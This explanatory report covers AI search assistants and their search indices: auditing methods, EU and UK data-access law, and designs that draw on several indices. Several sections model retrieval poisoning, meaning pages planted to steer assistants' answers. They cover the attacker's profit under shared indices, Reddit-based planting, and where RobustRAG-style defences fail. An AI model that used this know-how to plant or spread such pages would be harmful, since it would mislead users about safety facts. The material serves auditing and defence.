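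Checking claims is most practical when one source has clear authority. An assistant can check a support number against the company's own website, and a login address against a stored list of official ones. Netcraft advises users to save the correct addresses themselves. No source has that authority on which restaurant or antivirus program is best, so an assistant would have to establish whether favourable pages come from different people, which may not be clear from their wording.

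### How a shared index changes the attacker's reward

An attacker's expected profit depends on how many assistants a planted page can reach:

profit = *v* × Σᵢ *n*ᵢ*r*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *c*

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of relevant questions that assistant *i* receives, *r*ᵢ is the chance that it retrieves the page, and *a*ᵢ is the chance that it then repeats the message. Each affected answer is worth *v* to the attacker, and *c* is the total cost of getting the page into the results.

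Sharing an index can make an otherwise unprofitable attack profitable. Suppose four assistants each receive 10,000 relevant questions, retrieve an attacker's page for 10% of them and repeat its message in 10% of those cases. If each of the 100 affected answers per assistant is worth $10 to the attacker, each assistant yields $1,000. If a good position in one index costs $1,500, the attacker loses $500 on every assistant that has its own index. But if all four share an index, the attacker pays $1,500 once, earns $4,000 and makes a profit of $2,500.

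The real advantage is smaller when assistants write different queries. Co-STORM and STORM both used Google's results, but only 37 of the 181 user-generated pages that came up repeatedly for at least one agent did so for both. Resistant models also reduce the reward, because *a*ᵢ is close to zero for them whatever the search returns.

Separate indices protect assistants less when the attacker posts on a site that every index crawls. A single Reddit comment, for example, can enter all of them. Reddit's moderators may be better placed to stop such an attack than any index owner. After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their study, a community about medical supplements changed its moderation because of such attempts. If the planted page is instead on the attacker's own site, the owner of a shared index can remove it from the results of all four assistants at once.

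## How to audit the influence of a search index

If an assistant calls the recalled Calder 40 heater safe, the index may lack the recall notice, the ranking may place the notice too low to reach the model, or the model may receive it and still answer wrongly. Auditors can tell these causes apart by changing one part of the system at a time.

### Five comparisons

Selvam and Ghosh's comparison of Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl is a good starting point because they changed only the supplier. They also logged every search, result, opened page and answer. But swapping suppliers changes the index, ranking and snippets together, so a full audit also needs other comparisons.

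| What the auditors change | What they keep fixed | What a difference in the answers measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything they can control | Ordinary variation between runs |
| The model | A saved set of results | The effect of the model |
| The order of the results | The pages, snippets and model | The effect of ranking position |
| One result, which they remove | The other results and the model | The effect of that page |
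| The supplier | The model and its queries | The combined effect of index, ranking and snippets |

For the second, third and fourth comparisons, auditors save a supplier's results and give them to the model again, either unchanged or with a change. When they remove the recall notice, they should move the next result up, as a real search would. Otherwise the model also receives less text, which could change its answer.

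Searching for the notice's exact title can help show whether the notice is missing from the index or was ranked too low to appear. If the supplier returns the notice, the index contains it and the ranking kept it out of the original results. If the supplier doesn't return it, the index may lack it or a filter may be hiding it, and an outsider can't tell which.

The auditors should also run the supplier swap twice, first with fixed queries and then with the model writing its own. Fixed queries better isolate differences between the suppliers' results. But a model often bases its second query on the first results, so only the second run shows the supplier's full effect on the product.

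### Choosing and repeating the questions

AI companies don't publish their users' questions, so auditors have to build their own sample of questions. Liu and colleagues divided their 120 questions equally among products, technical documentation, news, and opinions and experiences. An equal split helps compare assistants, but the average result doesn't describe everyday use. Selvam and Ghosh grouped an existing set of questions by subject, by how quickly the answers change and by whether the search results conflict, then drew at random from each group. The random draw prevents researchers from picking questions that favour one supplier.

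The sample should include obscure subjects. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that repeating a query changed the sources more for small communities than for large ones. An audit of popular subjects alone would make the system look more stable than it is. Auditors should also ask each question with search turned off, to learn which answers depend on search.

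There is no standard number of repeats. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes a proposal for seven or eight runs per question, based on a small set of Swiss queries, but treats it only as a starting point. The survey recommends repeating each measurement until the confidence interval is narrow enough for the decision at hand. If an assistant makes a false claim in two of eight runs of a question, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying error rate on that question is 7% to 59%. With 12 false answers in 48 runs, the observed rate is still 25%, but the interval narrows to 15% to 39%.

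How many times auditors should run each question also depends on what they measure. *Ask Again* (2026) points out that earlier recommendations cover whether a brand or source appears, or its share of citations, but not the order of items within an answer. It ran each question 50 times within minutes to study that order.

Repeating a test over a longer period can reveal changes that a quick series misses. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) collected citations from three AI search products daily for nine days and also at ten-minute intervals. The ranking of cited sites was unstable, even among frequently cited sites. Sielinski works for a company that measures AI visibility and has an interest in showing that one measurement is not enough, but the academic studies support the same conclusion.

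Identical results from repeated data collection can also mislead. Tannenbaum found that the citations collected on June 4 and June 5 were identical. The assistants might have given the same answers on both days, or the second day's data might have been a stored copy of the first day's, so Tannenbaum didn't count the match as evidence of stability.

### The sample for a ten-point rise

Suppose auditors want to know whether removing regulators' notices makes an assistant more likely to call recalled products safe. They expect this false claim in 25% of answers with the notices and 35% without them. The number of independent answers needed in each condition is approximately:

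*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.25 and *p*₂ is 0.35. At 5% significance, auditors accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, so *z*₁ is 1.96. With 80% power, they have an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, so *z*₂ is 0.84. The result is 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2275) / 0.01, or about 325. A more cautious formula gives 329, so 330 per condition is a sensible target. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30% would take about 1,250 per condition, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample.

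Asking about one heater 330 times would not meet the target, because it would give a precise rate for that heater but no information about other products. If the model knows about the heater from training, all 330 answers benefit from that knowledge.

The same problem arises, less severely, with 33 products and ten answers about each. A correlation *ρ* describes how alike the answers to the same question are, from 0 for no more alike than answers to different questions to 1 for identical. With *m* answers per question and *N* answers in total, the number of independent answers they are worth is:

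*N*ₑ = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

If *ρ* is 0.5, the 330 answers provide as much information as 330 / 5.5 = 60 independent ones. Running each product more times would add little, because even an unlimited number of answers about the 33 products would be equivalent to only 66 independent ones. To match 330 independent answers with ten runs per product, the auditors would need 182 products and 1,820 answers in each condition.

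Using the same products in both conditions usually reduces the number needed, because each product serves as its own comparison. The analysis has to account for this pairing. Selvam and Ghosh repeatedly drew whole questions at random, keeping each question's results together, and recalculated the difference between suppliers each time. Tannenbaum did the same with prompts, 10,000 times. The spread of the recalculated differences gives a confidence interval that doesn't treat related answers as independent.

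Auditors should choose their main comparison before they see any answers. If they test ten unrelated pages at 5% significance and none has an effect, they still have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

### Other causes of a difference

Personalised queries can also make answers differ. In the main citation survey, Liu and colleagues asked each question in a new conversation, randomised their order and connected from a region that suited the assistant. In their later publishing experiments, they turned memory off where the product allowed it. An audit with clean accounts measures the effect of the index more clearly, but personalised answers need a separate test with several realistic accounts.

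Time is harder to control. If auditors finish with one supplier before starting the next, as Selvam and Ghosh did, a page that changes in between could look like a difference between suppliers. Randomizing the order of suppliers for each question would spread such changes evenly across them.

AI companies also change their products without announcing it, as *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) notes. Auditors can detect such updates by including control questions that the index change shouldn't affect. Suppose false claims about recalled products rise from 25% to 35% after an index changes, while false claims on the control questions rise from 25% to 31%. If the update affected both groups equally, auditors would attribute only about four of the ten points to the index change.

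The same study compared ways of accessing models from one family and found patterns linked to the interface and the search settings. Auditors can swap search suppliers or edit results only through a developer interface, but most people use the consumer product. Auditors should therefore repeat some of the questions in the consumer product before claiming that its users face the same effect.

Pages can disappear before anyone checks them. When Seo and colleagues tried to collect the 396,670 addresses their ten models had cited, they could retrieve only 58.3%. Failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites, which often block automated visitors, so the sample under-represents the sources that most need checking. Saving the text the model received, at the moment it answers, avoids this loss.

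### Blind scoring

Before scoring, auditors should write down what counts as a false claim. "The Calder 40 is safe overnight" would count, while "the manufacturer says it is safe, but a regulator has recalled it" would not. The scorers shouldn't know which supplier or condition produced an answer. Hiding the citations also helps, because a familiar site could influence their judgement.

Large audits often use a language model as the judge, which adds another source of error. *ASSERT* (2026) tested conversational systems for deception under several reasonable sets of measurement choices. Changing the judge or the amount of evidence required for a violation changed both the reported rate and the systems' ranking.

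Suppose a judge correctly identifies 90% of answers with a false claim and 90% of those without one. True rates of 25% and 35% would appear as 30% and 38%. The difference shrinks from ten points to eight, and the auditors would need about 550 independent answers per condition to detect it, instead of 330. A judge that makes more mistakes with one supplier's answers is worse, because it can make the rates appear to differ when they don't.

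Researchers can measure these errors by having people check the labels. Selvam and Ghosh had only one person check 180 of their judge's labels, with the supplier's name hidden, and that person agreed with 94.3% of the 174 that were clear enough to decide. Seo and colleagues had three people label 200 examples for each scale, which also showed how often people disagree with one another.

### What citations can't show

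Anyone can collect an assistant's citations. Citations from enough repeated runs show which publishers the assistant cites, how concentrated its citations are, and whether the cited pages support the claims beside them, but not why a page is absent.

Suppose two assistants each cite a regulator in 10% of answers. The first assistant's search returns the regulator's page for 20% of questions, and its model cites the page in half of those cases. The second assistant's search returns the page for 80% of questions, but its model cites it in only one case in eight. Improving the first assistant requires better retrieval, while the second needs a model that makes better use of the search results.

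| What auditors want to know | The least they need |
|---|---|
| Which publishers does the assistant cite? | Citations from repeated runs |
| Did the assistant ever search for a recall? | The queries |
| Did the search return the notice? | All results, including uncited ones, with their ranks |
| Did the model see the warning? | The snippets and page text passed to the model |
| Did the index contain the notice? | A lookup by the page's address, or the supplier's list of candidates |
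| Did a change to the index or ranking remove it? | Dated version records from the supplier |
| Did the missing notice change the answer? | A replay with and without the notice |

Anyone can complete the first row. A developer who connects a model to a search API can save the material for the next three rows, as Selvam and Ghosh did. Someone testing a finished product can usually get only part of that material. The rows about the index require the supplier's help. Auditors can run a replay once they have the results and access to the same model.

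### Tracing a page with a marker

A marker is a harmless invented detail that appears on only one page, such as a made-up pattern name on a knitting page. If an assistant later repeats the name, that page is almost certainly the source.

Liu and colleagues first asked ten assistants about each invented subject and searched the web for it. They went ahead only if fewer than 5% of the assistants already gave a substantive answer, which with ten assistants means none. They then checked later answers for markers, which can reveal that a model used a page without citing it. Two researchers independently reviewed possible paraphrases and counted unresolved cases as no match.

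Auditors could learn more by placing several markers on one page. A marker in the opening lines may reach the model in a snippet, while one near the end will usually reach it only if the model opens the page.

Markers could also help identify which search index an assistant uses. Auditors could publish two pages on separate sites, each with its own marker, and set one site to admit only Google's crawler and the other only Bing's. If ChatGPT repeated the marker from the Google-only site, the page probably came through Google's index, even if a scraper delivered it. The test would fail if a third site copied the page or a crawler ignored a site's settings, so auditors would need to check for both.

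If a model repeats an invented name planted on a web page as a marker, this proves that a page can reach the model's answers. But no other pages compete with the planted one, so the marker's success rate doesn't show how easily a false page could displace a regulator's advice.

Real users may see a published marker, so its invented detail shouldn't concern health, safety, money, elections or a real person, and the page should tell human readers that it is part of a test. Auditors should use their own site where possible, since test posts on other sites can break those sites' rules and add to their moderators' work.

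Auditors can't fully withdraw a marker either. Doubao still cited some of Liu and colleagues' articles after the researchers had deleted them. Replacing the text with a correction at the same address may be better than deleting the page, because an index that updates its copy will then store the correction. For riskier subjects, auditors should add the test text to saved search results instead of publishing it on the web.

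### What regulators and researchers can inspect in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, places extra duties on services that the European Commission designates as very large. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA on August 31, 2026, and ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of ChatGPT search users in the EU at 159.1 million. They consider it unsettled whether the duties also cover answers ChatGPT gives without search, but argue that OpenAI may have to assess those answers as part of a "related system".

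Google and Microsoft were already among the companies with designated services, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. Researchers can therefore ask for data about Google Search and Bing directly, but they have no such right against an undesignated supplier, such as a small scraper.

| DSA power | Who can use it | Does it reach a search supplier? |
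|---|---|---|
| Access to public data (Article 40(12)) | Independent researchers | Only for a designated service |
| Access to internal data (Article 40(4)) | Researchers approved by a national regulator | Only for a designated service |
| Requests for information (Article 67) | The Commission | Yes, if the supplier may know about a suspected infringement |
| Access to databases and algorithms (Article 72) | The Commission | Only for a designated service |

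Researchers who want internal data must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. Their research must also concern a systemic risk, such as harm to public health, consumer protection or elections. A study of how often ChatGPT misses safety recalls would probably qualify, but a study of one heater might not. The national regulator normally has 80 working days to send the company a request or explain why it can't, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

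The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of the data that researchers can request, including the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. It also says that companies should supply documentation such as changelogs. It doesn't mention search queries, uncited results or index versions, but the examples aren't a complete list. Commercial secrecy alone doesn't automatically justify refusing a request, though a regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment where they can't copy the data.

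Under these rules, OpenAI might have to supply the results it received from Bing, but it can't supply pages that Bing filtered out before sending them. To get those, researchers would have to make a second request to Microsoft, but it is unclear whether Bing's designation covers Web IQ, which Microsoft sells to developers rather than to the public.

The Commission can go further and, under Article 67, demand information from any business that may reasonably know about a suspected infringement, which could include Brave or a scraper. This power depends on a suspicion, so it isn't suited to routine monitoring. Article 72 lets the Commission order a designated company to provide access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them. Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces both articles. *DSA Recital 96* adds that regulators may require data on the accuracy, functioning and testing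 of algorithmic systems.

Designated companies must publish their risk assessments and audit reports, but they may remove confidential information from the public versions as long as regulators get the full ones, according to the text of the law published by the Council of the EU.

By May 20, 2026, researchers had used these rights to file almost 50 requests for internal data and had received no data, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). One of the first requests came from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which wanted to know how many people still visit websites after seeing an AI Overview (*Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*). A separate EU decision on Google's search data, adopted in July 2026, is meant to help competitors rather than auditors.

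### British powers

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom demand information from search services, including demonstrations of how their algorithms work. Ofcom can also demand information from others who appear to have what it needs, which can include a search service's supplier. Ofcom said in 2024 that an AI tool counts as a search service if it searches more than one website or database. But Ofcom can use these powers only for its online safety work, which mostly concerns illegal content and the protection of children, so they usually wouldn't cover an ordinary false claim about a heater.

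The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) require a company to carry out a specified test, which makes the power well suited to an audit. The CMA could in principle require Google to compare results with and without a ranking change, but only for the CMA's work on competition in digital markets. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to give researchers a right of access to data about online safety, but the act doesn't by itself give them access to any company's logs.

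### A minimum disclosure record

Since the law reaches suppliers only in part, assistants should keep a record that makes most audits possible without a legal demand. It could have three levels of access:

| Who gets it | What it contains |
|---|---|
| The user | The time, model version and queries; the supplier and index behind each result; all results in order, including uncited ones |
| Approved auditors | The exact text that reached the model; labels for the index and ranking versions; filters applied; location and language settings |
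| Regulators | The candidates that the supplier removed or demoted, with reasons; ranking scores |

With the first level, the owner of a Calder 40 could see that the assistant had never searched for a recall. With the second, auditors could replay the answer with the recall notice added. The third would show whether the supplier had suppressed the notice.

Privacy is the strongest objection to keeping such records, because a query can reveal an illness or a home address. Companies could limit the risk by letting users delete their records and by giving auditors logs from test accounts. Auditors could still use a random sample of real logs, with personal details removed, to choose realistic questions.

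Sampling also limits the storage an audit needs. In Selvam and Ghosh's test, Brave's results averaged about 9,000 tokens per question, or roughly 36 kilobytes of text. Storing that much for each of the 1.2 billion queries ChatGPT received daily in March 2025 would take about 43 terabytes a day, while a sample of one in 1,000 would take 43 gigabytes.

Suppliers can fairly call their ranking scores trade secrets, but any developer who uses a search API can already see its results, their order and the snippets. A version label such as "index 412" reveals almost nothing about how the index works, but it lets auditors check whether answers changed when the index did. Contracts are a bigger obstacle than trade secrecy. Selvam and Ghosh published their code and results but withheld the raw search results, partly to comply with suppliers' policies, so nobody else can check their labels against the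 original text. Suppliers could add an exception for audits to their terms.

Manipulators would benefit most from ranking scores and spam filter details, because they could adjust a page until it passed, which is a good reason to show these only to regulators. The list of uncited results would help manipulators a little by revealing which pages came close to being cited. But they can already buy search results for less than a cent per query and test their pages against them, whereas an ordinary user has no practical way to find out what the assistant left out.

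## Drawing on several indices for one answer

If an audit shows that an assistant's index lacks the recall notice for the fictional Calder 40 heater, the developer can add a second index that has it. The assistant could switch to the second index when the first fails, merge the results of both, or write a separate answer from each and compare the claims. These designs prevent different failures, and all work less well when the indices, or the pages in them, come from the same source.

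### Switching after a failure

Switching is the cheapest design because it runs a second search only when the first one fails. The agent described in *InfoAgent* (2025) searches Google and turns to Brave and Bing only if Google returns nothing. A rule like this would have kept an assistant working during Bing's outage in May 2024.

But an index that lacks the recall notice still returns other pages about the heater, so the assistant doesn't switch to a second index. The altered results that Google sent to automated visitors in September 2026 wouldn't have triggered a switch either, because they looked like normal pages. A developer can add stricter triggers, such as searching a second index whenever a search on a safety question returns no page from a regulator.

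### Merging ranked lists

An assistant can also query several suppliers for each answer. The agent in *AgentOrchestra* (2025) can search Baidu, Bing, Brave, DuckDuckGo, Firecrawl and Google, then combine the results. These six services draw on fewer than six indices, because DuckDuckGo reuses other companies' results.

Search engines score pages on different scales, so a merging method can't simply add up their scores. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, introduced, uses only each page's position:

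score(*d*) = Σᵢ 1 / (*k* + *r*ᵢ(*d*))

Here *r*ᵢ(*d*) is the rank of page *d* in list *i*, and *k* is a constant, usually 60, that limits the advantage of first place. In practice, a page gets nothing from a list that omits it. Suppose two indices each return three pages about the Calder 40:

| Page | Rank in index A | Rank in index B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325 |
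| Recall notice | Missing | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| Review site | 2 | Missing | 1/62 = 0.0161 |
| Home magazine | 3 | Missing | 1/63 = 0.0159 |
| Fire service | Missing | 3 | 1/63 = 0.0159 |

If the assistant passes the top three pages to the model, the model's input includes the recall notice, which index A could not have supplied.

However, the formula strongly favours pages that both indices return. With ten results per list, a page ranked last on both lists scores 2/70, or 0.0286, and beats a page ranked first on only one. If three pages appeared on both lists, they would take all three places and the notice would not reach the model. A developer who adds an index to find what the first one lacks should therefore pass more results to the model, or reserve some places for pages that only one index found.

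Cormack and colleagues tested the method on rankings that research teams had submitted to retrieval competitions. The merged ranking usually beat the best single one, by about 4% to 5% on average. In one competition, though, the merged ranking scored 0.283 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best team, which had used human help, scored 0.352. Merging can therefore produce a worse ranking than the best list when that list is much better than the rest. The teams in each competition had searched the same documents, so the gains came from differences in ranking rather than from finding pages that others lacked.

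The method is still common. *IteraSim RAG* (2026) describes a system that uses it with *k* = 60 to merge the search results for four wordings of one question. The system also drops passages whose first 120 characters match, which is a simple way to keep near-identical text from taking up several places in the merged list.

### 44 correct answers out of 100

An assistant might answer more questions correctly by drawing on several suppliers. In Selvam and Ghosh's three-supplier experiment, the run with Firecrawl, the best single supplier, got 26 of 100 questions right, while at least one of the runs with Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl was right on 44. An assistant could score 44 only if it knew which answer was right whenever the three runs disagreed, and Selvam and Ghosh describe the figure as a ceiling reached with hindsight.

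Voting would recover little of the difference. Two or more runs gave the right answer on only 22 questions. An assistant that accepted any answer two runs shared, and otherwise used Firecrawl's, would get those 22 right. Only the Firecrawl run was right on another eight, and the assistant would miss any of these where the Brave and Tavily runs gave the same wrong answer. Its total would be between 22 and 30, so it might do worse than with Firecrawl alone. It would also use about 172,000 tokens per question instead of 58,000.

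Repeated runs with one supplier might produce part of the same gain. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran one agent three times on 107 planning and optimisation problems, with nothing changed between runs. At least one run succeeded on 47 problems, but all three succeeded on only 14. The average run therefore solved between 25 and 36 problems, so picking the best of the three runs for each problem with hindsight added at least 11. These problems weren't search tasks, so the gain from repeating a search could be larger or smaller.

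In *WatchPoint* (2026), Selvam and Ghosh kept the model's randomness at its minimum, but a web-development agent still switched between passing and failing on 11.5% of 980 tasks. Search results also vary. For *DR Tulu* (2025), researchers sent Google the same 100 queries twice and got noticeably different results even when the two requests were almost simultaneous. The differences were larger when the requests were a week apart.

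Repeated runs can also improve an assistant's answers even when the right answer isn't known. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) describes a way to average the predictions of parallel runs as the model writes its answer. With eight runs, the search agent WebSailor-32B improved from 50.4% to 57.6% on a test of difficult searches. A much smaller version of the agent got worse with four or eight runs.

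Repeated runs with one supplier can find pages that the agent missed through a poor query, but not pages that the supplier's index lacks. A fair test of extra suppliers would therefore compare one run with each of three suppliers against three runs with one.

### Answering from each page separately

When an assistant puts all its search results into one prompt, a single planted page can affect how the model treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system designed to prevent this. The system normally retrieves ten passages and has the model answer the question from each one alone. It then extracts keywords from the ten answers, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model writes its final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

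One planted passage can therefore add only one to a keyword's count, however persuasive it is. In the simplest case, a multiple-choice question, each passage counts as one vote. If the leading answer is ahead by more votes than the attacker has passages, nothing the attacker writes can change the result. For open questions, Xiang and colleagues check every set of keywords that an attacker could make the system keep.

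Using Mistral-7B, a small open model, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of 100 questions about recent events without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, it was guaranteed to answer correctly whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten passages. It did better against the two attacks tested, answering 72% correctly under each, while the ordinary system fell to 5% with planted instructions and 16% with planted falsehoods.

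The guarantee assumes that the attacker controls few of the retrieved passages and that useful honest passages outnumber planted ones. When the attacker controlled five of the ten passages, the researchers could guarantee nothing. The method also doesn't help if the index owner has removed the page with the correct answer.

RobustRAG can also discard a true claim that appears on only one page. In the version for short answers, a keyword has to appear in at least a fifth of the answers, or in three if that is fewer. Suppose six pages answer the question about the Calder 40 and only the regulator's notice mentions a recall. The word "recall" then appears in one answer instead of the required two, so the system drops it, as it would a planted falsehood.

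Later methods give some sources more weight than others. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the search ranking as a sign of reliability. The system also answers from each page separately, but then a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked pages. It then answers from the full text of those pages. The researchers' proof assumes that an attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages and that the second model makes few mistakes.

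Keeping the full text helps with longer answers. When GPT-4o mini wrote biographies without an attack, it scored 80.1 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 61.2 with RobustRAG. But the largest consistent set can be the wrong one. Suppose an assistant retrieves five pages about the Calder 40. Three, from the manufacturer, a review site and a home magazine, favour overnight use, while two, from the regulator and the fire service, advise against it. If the checker detects the contradiction, the system keeps the three favourable pages and discards both warnings.

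A reliability score for each source could correct this. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, have a model answer a set of test questions from each source separately. All sources' votes start with equal weight. The system finds the winning answer to each question, reweights each source by how often it agreed with the winners, and repeats the process. With *N* sources, a source that agrees a fraction *w* of the time gets a weight of *Nw* − 1. With four sources, one that agrees 90% of the time has a weight of 2.6 and can outvote two that agree half the time, whose weights are 1 each.

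A regulator with a good record could thus outweigh several shops. But the system measures agreement, not truth, so if most sources copy the same error, it lowers the weight of the source that corrects them. For subjects with a recognised authority, a developer might do better to set the weights by hand.

These defences also do little about accurate pages that someone has rewritten to attract citations, because such pages don't contradict other sources. Li and colleagues point out that RobustRAG and similar methods are designed for attacks that contain falsehoods, instructions or a planted answer.

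### A vote among three indices

An assistant can give each index one vote in the same way. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of poisoning each of three indices, and the attempts succeed or fail independently. The chance of poisoning at least two is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

If the indices always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with one index. If half of each index's risk comes from something they share, such as a Reddit comment that all three crawl, the chance falls to about 5.8%.

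Voting and merging protect against different problems. In the table, each index also has a 10% chance of lacking a true page. Merging here means passing on every page that any index returns, while voting means accepting a claim only if at least two suppliers' results support it.

| Design | True page has no effect | False page has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| One index | 10% | 10% |
| Merging three independent indices | 0.1% | 27.1% |
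| Voting among three independent indices | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Merging, but two suppliers share an index | 1% | 19% |
| Voting, but two suppliers share an index | 10% | 10% |

Merging results from all three suppliers almost ensures that the model sees the recall notice, but it also lets an attacker reach the model through any one of them. Voting reduces both the risk of missing the notice and the risk of accepting the attacker's content. If two of the three suppliers resell the same index, however, that index always has a majority.

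### Copies that look like confirmation

Resold results also distort reciprocal rank fusion. Suppose the assistant that merged two lists adds a scraper that copies index A's results. The manufacturer's score rises to 0.0489, the review site's to 0.0323 and the magazine's to 0.0317. The recall notice stays at 0.0164 and falls from second place to fourth, so a model given only the top three pages no longer receives it. Removing duplicate pages from the merged list doesn't fix this, because the formula has already counted index A's ranking twice. The developer has to find out which suppliers share an index and count each index only once.

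Even truly separate indices can hold copies of the same report. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many matching articles were outside the sample. They classified 150 matched pairs. The most common causes were news agency stories (52 pairs), sharing between titles with the same owner (40) and other syndication (22), while 27 pairs were false matches.

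Models can mistake such copies for separate confirmation. The researchers showed four models false claims about invented people, either in one report or in three identical reports from different outlets:

| Model | Accepted the claim after one report | After three identical reports | After three, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
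| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small open models, Llama and phi4, treated the copies as confirmation, and the note had little effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually accepted a claim from a single report, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that came with the note, including true ones, although it had accepted 64% of the false claims from one report without a note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting the copies as one source.

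Metales and colleagues also tried removing copies before the model saw them. They inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and kept one report from each group of copies. With the copies removed, phi4 accepted 9% of the copied lies instead of 57% to 67%. Its acceptance rate for true claims also fell by 2.4 percentage points.

Rewording makes copies harder to find. Comparing short word sequences caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that AI models had rewritten. The researchers therefore treated a later article as a copy if less than 40% of its names, numbers and quotations were missing from an earlier one. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports.

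The copy-detection test caught just 17% of articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own. It also can't detect outlets that agree to publish the same lie without copying each other. Each missed copy counts as a new source, so an attacker gains by publishing more copies. If a test catches 92% of copies, there is a 57% chance that it will miss at least one of ten (1 − 0.92¹⁰).

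Deployed assistants sometimes cite several pages that rest on one source. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traced the citations in 256 answers from Yuanbao, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. In 33.2% of the answers, several of the cited URLs led back to the same original evidence. Every answer had passed a correctness check, so testing accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

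They also trained a small model to grade how well an answer uses its sources. It checks whether at least two cited pages support the main claim, whether those pages have separate origins, and how the answer handles disagreement. It graded 83.9% of 1,160 test answers correctly. However, the model is given only the retrieved pages, so it may not detect that two articles are based on the same press release if neither mentions it.

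### When one good index is better

Using more indices is more expensive and slower. At $7 per 1,000 searches for Web IQ and $5 for Brave's cheaper tier in 2025, an answer that needs ten searches costs 7 cents with Web IQ alone and 12 cents with both. An assistant that queries its suppliers simultaneously still has to wait for the slowest. If each of three suppliers takes more than a second for 5% of requests, and the delays are independent, about 14% of merged searches will take that long. Generating separate answers also adds computing time, and RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. Each extra supplier also receives the user's query, which may be private.

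A weaker index can also make answers worse by adding distracting pages like those that misled GPT-5.4 mini in Hu and colleagues' test. Developers may gain more by improving the search they already have. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) kept the documents fixed and replaced keyword matching with a stronger embedding-based search. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1%, and the models tended to need fewer searches.

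One good index is better than several for common facts, which appear on many pages, and for any question where the available alternatives resell the same results or are much worse. A second index is worth adding when few pages contain the fact and missing one could cause harm. The assistant should then merge the results to find the page, and check who published it instead of counting how many pages agree. For a product recall, it may not need a second general index, because it can search the regulator's list of recalls.

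## Opening the supply of search indices

An assistant can check a second index only if someone has built one. Google estimated in 2020 that Apple would need to spend about $20 billion to reproduce Google's search infrastructure, according to the 2024 US court decision that found Google had an illegal monopoly. A smaller search engine costs much less. Within about two years, Brave was serving results only from its own index, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Regulators are trying to help more companies do the same by making Google share data or results, and the EU has funded a public index.

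### What makes an index expensive

Storing the text of web pages is one of the smaller costs. If each of Brave's 40 billion pages contained 10 kilobytes of text, the total would be 400 terabytes, which fits on 20 large hard disks. Embeddings for five passages per page, at one kilobyte each, would add 200 terabytes. The expensive part is keeping several copies on machines fast enough to search them in a fraction of a second.

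To keep an index current, its owner has to continually revisit pages and predict which ones have changed. The owner also has to keep out spam, and spammers adapt to each new filter.

Even a well-funded search engine may be refused permission to crawl websites. Many large websites allow only a few crawlers to save bandwidth, but nearly all allow Google's because they need to appear in its results, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, which examines the European Commission's reasons for making Google share search data.

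Click data, the records of what people searched for, saw and clicked, is also hard to buy. It helps a search engine improve its rankings, which attracts more users and produces more data. The Commission put Google's worldwide share of searches at about 90% in February 2026 and Bing's at about 5%. The gap matters most for rare queries. Over 13 months, 80–90% of the different queries Google received came from only one person each, so a smaller search engine may never receive most of them.

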